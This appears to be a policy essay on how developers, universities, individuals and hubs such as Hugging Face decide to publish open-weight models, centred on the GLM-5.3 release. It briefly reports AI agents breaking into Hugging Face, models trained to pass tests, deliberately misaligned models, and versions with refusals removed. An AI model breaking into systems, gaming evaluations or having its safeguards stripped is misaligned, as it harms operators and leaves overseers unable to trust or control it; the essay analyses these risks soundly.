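Defenders had little time to fix the flaws that Z.AI's models had already found. baeke.info (2026) reports that Z.AI's public ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, of which 53 had been disclosed and 2,383 were still under embargo. Eleven days, or even two weeks, is short compared with the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers, normally gives software makers to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. After the release, attackers could use the same model to search for the embargoed flaws. But fixes for those flaws may already have been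 in preparation, and the partners may have used their early access well. Nobody has published figures that would show whether this happened.

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and AISI sees that lag as time for defenders with access to the closed models to act. The lag was four to seven months in AISI's July results, so an 11-day pause lengthens it by less than a tenth.

Z.AI also announced the publication date before it had finished the safety evaluation. It could still have postponed the release again if the results were bad, but the announcement made doing so more embarrassing. It did not say what results would have led it to withhold the weights.

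While Z.AI was still holding back GLM-5.3, it published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with about 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads, against 94,403 for the larger model. Delaying only the larger model made sense if Flash is much weaker at building attacks, but achieved little if Flash is almost as good. Z.AI would have needed to test both models to know which was the case.

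Z.AI's safety reasons for the delay are hard to separate from its commercial ones. The delay made it the only source of GLM-5.3 for a while, and the announcement advertised the model as a rival to Anthropic's. The launch didn't obviously please investors, since eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company's shares fell nearly 4 per cent that day. None of this shows that the safety reason was false. A developer can make such a reason more credible by publishing the tests it ran during the delay and saying what changed as a result.

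Critics of the release have interests too. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably speed up threats significantly. OpenAI sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and some of its agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

### Approval at Google, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek

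Google gives the team that builds a model less influence over the evidence used in release decisions than most developers do. According to the model card of Gemma 3, an open-weight family from March 2025, separate staff run the tests that inform the decision. They share general findings with the developers but keep the test questions secret, which protects against one problem with automatic tests, that a model can be trained to pass them. The results go to Google's Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review, so everyone involved still works for Google.

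Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model with potentially dangerous capabilities. They receive a written case that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The Deployment Safety Board, which reportedly should have approved WizardLM-2, is a separate body, and the framework doesn't make clear which of the two approves a small open-weight model.

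Under the framework Meta published in February 2025, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Two months later, Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published no assessment of these models against the framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one, and Meta may have done the assessment privately, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had followed the framework. Meta has since adopted an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the 2025 framework is evidence about the Llama 4 release but not about Meta's current decisions.

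DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. It published the results of its safety tests about eight months later, with a paper on the model in *Nature*. The results could still inform users and later developers, but people had already copied the weights. DeepSeek hasn't described a body that approved R1's release.

Government testing often comes too late as well. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.AI published the weights.

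| Release | Who decided | Evidence before release | Hosted stage first? | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Malicious fine-tuning and comparison with rivals | No | Method and scores |
| Inkling, 2026 | Not disclosed | Internal tests, four outside testers, removal of refusals | Only for testers | Methods and conclusions, no scores |
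| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Not disclosed | Cyber tests and a safety evaluation | Yes, for about 11 days | Cyber scores, no safety results |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | Internal review that includes a safety council | Tests by staff outside the development team | No | Summary of findings |
| Llama 4, 2025 | A leadership team, according to the policy | No public assessment under Meta's framework | No | Model card with general safety information |
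| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Not disclosed | Unclear | No | Safety tests about eight months later |

Only GLM-5.3 had a public hosted stage before its weights were released, and its developer disclosed less about safety than OpenAI, which released weights without a hosted stage. A hosted stage is therefore weak evidence of how well a company examined a model. The table also can't show how many models these companies decided to keep private, because they rarely announce such decisions.

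### Whether fine-tuned versions get their own review

In the GLM-5.3 delay, the developer reviewed a fine-tuned model separately because its abilities had changed. Companies can also reuse an earlier review. In October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI ran some new safety tests but didn't repeat the malicious fine-tuning. It reasoned that the earlier worst-case results still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data.

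This is close to the standing approvals described for the small team, and it depends on knowing what was in the new data. It would have been a weak argument for GLM-5.3 because Z.AI had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks.

Companies also fine-tune and publish other developers' models. In April 2025, Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons and to give fewer harmful answers. Microsoft compared the two models on both points.

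### University groups and deliberately misaligned models

University researchers who build a model usually decide for themselves whether to publish its weights. In March 2023, a Stanford group fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA into a chat model called Alpaca for less than $600. The group published the data and training code at once but asked Meta before releasing the weights, because LLaMA's licence restricted them. It also opened a public demo but closed it within days, citing the cost and the model's false statements.

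Research ethics boards rarely fill this gap. They mainly protect people who take part in studies, and under US federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board might ask whether volunteers agreed to have their messages in the training data without considering what strangers could do with the model. In 2022, other Stanford researchers proposed a review board to help the field develop shared norms for releasing models, but no such board decides what researchers put on hubs.

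Some researchers publish models that they have made worse on purpose. Betley's team fine-tuned both GPT-4o and an open-weight Qwen model on insecure code, and put the Qwen version on Hugging Face. Turner and Soligo's team also published its misaligned models. Other researchers can then look inside the weights for the cause of the misalignment, or check whether a proposed test detects it. Thinking Machines makes a similar case for open weights in general, pointing out that researchers who studied such weights directly learned how easily refusals can be removed.

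These models are hard to publish automatically. A gate with an alignment test would reject them for the misaligned behaviour their makers intended. If the makers turned the test off for the whole project, the gate would no longer catch a model that was dangerous in some other way. A person can approve an exception for a particular model after considering its purpose, its capabilities, and whether its page makes its behaviour obvious.

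Publishing a badly behaved model with half a billion parameters usually adds little risk, because it can't do much that its base model couldn't. Accidents are more likely than misuse. Someone might merge the model into another one, or download a compressed copy whose page lacks the original's warning. Putting "misaligned" in the repository's name helps, since people often keep part of the name when they copy a model. An access gate would reduce accidents further, but it would slow the research that justified publication.

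### Individuals and automatic converters

An individual who fine-tunes a model normally has no reviewer, written policy or outside tester. Hugging Face's model card template has sections for limitations and evaluation, but people can leave them empty. In 2024, researchers led by Weixin Liang examined 32,111 model cards on the site and found that people filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. When a section is empty, a user can't tell whether the developer skipped the tests or ran them without reporting the results.

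Many of these people publish models that summarise court documents or play characters, and review by a committee would add little. Others deliberately remove a model's refusals. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. A person who uploads one of these versions has decided to release a particular model, but that decision isn't the kind of review a release gate is meant to provide.

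GLM-5.3's page lists 37 quantisations, or compressed copies, and only 3 fine-tuned versions. By 2 September, compressed copies from the company Unsloth had 74,544 downloads, compared with 94,403 for Z.AI's original. Some accounts run software that finds new models, compresses them and uploads the results. Hugging Face also offers a tool that lets anyone convert a public model in a web browser.

Automatic converters republish models that someone else has already made public. The added risk is often low, but automatic conversion can spread a mistake. If a team publishes its support assistant by accident and withdraws it an hour later, a converter may already have published a copy without the converter's owner ever seeing the model's name.

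Operators of such accounts could reduce this problem with little effort by having their software wait a day before copying a new model, skip repositories behind an access gate, and check regularly whether the original still exists. If the original had disappeared, the software could hide the copy until someone found out why. This would give publishers some time to correct accidents, though compressed versions of popular models would become available a little later.

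### What hubs check and remove

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and for leaked passwords and access keys. It also checks older weight files in the "pickle" format, which can run code on a user's computer when opened. A newer format, safetensors, holds the weights without executable code. These checks protect the person loading the file, but they don't test what the model can do. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged, and the site removed them within a day of the company's report.

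Hugging Face learns of harmful behaviour largely through complaints. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published a model he had fine-tuned on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for its racism. Hugging Face disabled access to the model after public criticism. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that the site was hosting more than 5,000 image models made to imitate real people without their consent. Users had moved them there after Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned such models.

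Hugging Face doesn't remove models just because they don't refuse requests, as shown by the thousands of such models that 10a Labs found there. This policy is defensible because safety researchers and security teams use these models, but it means that someone who publishes a dangerous fine-tuned model can't rely on the hub to stop it.

The number of models also makes individual review impractical. One moderator spending a minute on each of the Hub's 2 million models would need about 17 years of full-time work, not counting new uploads. A hub could instead look closely at a small group, such as models whose downloads rise quickly or models derived from a base with strong cyber skills. But a rule based on downloads would flag a model only after people already have copies.
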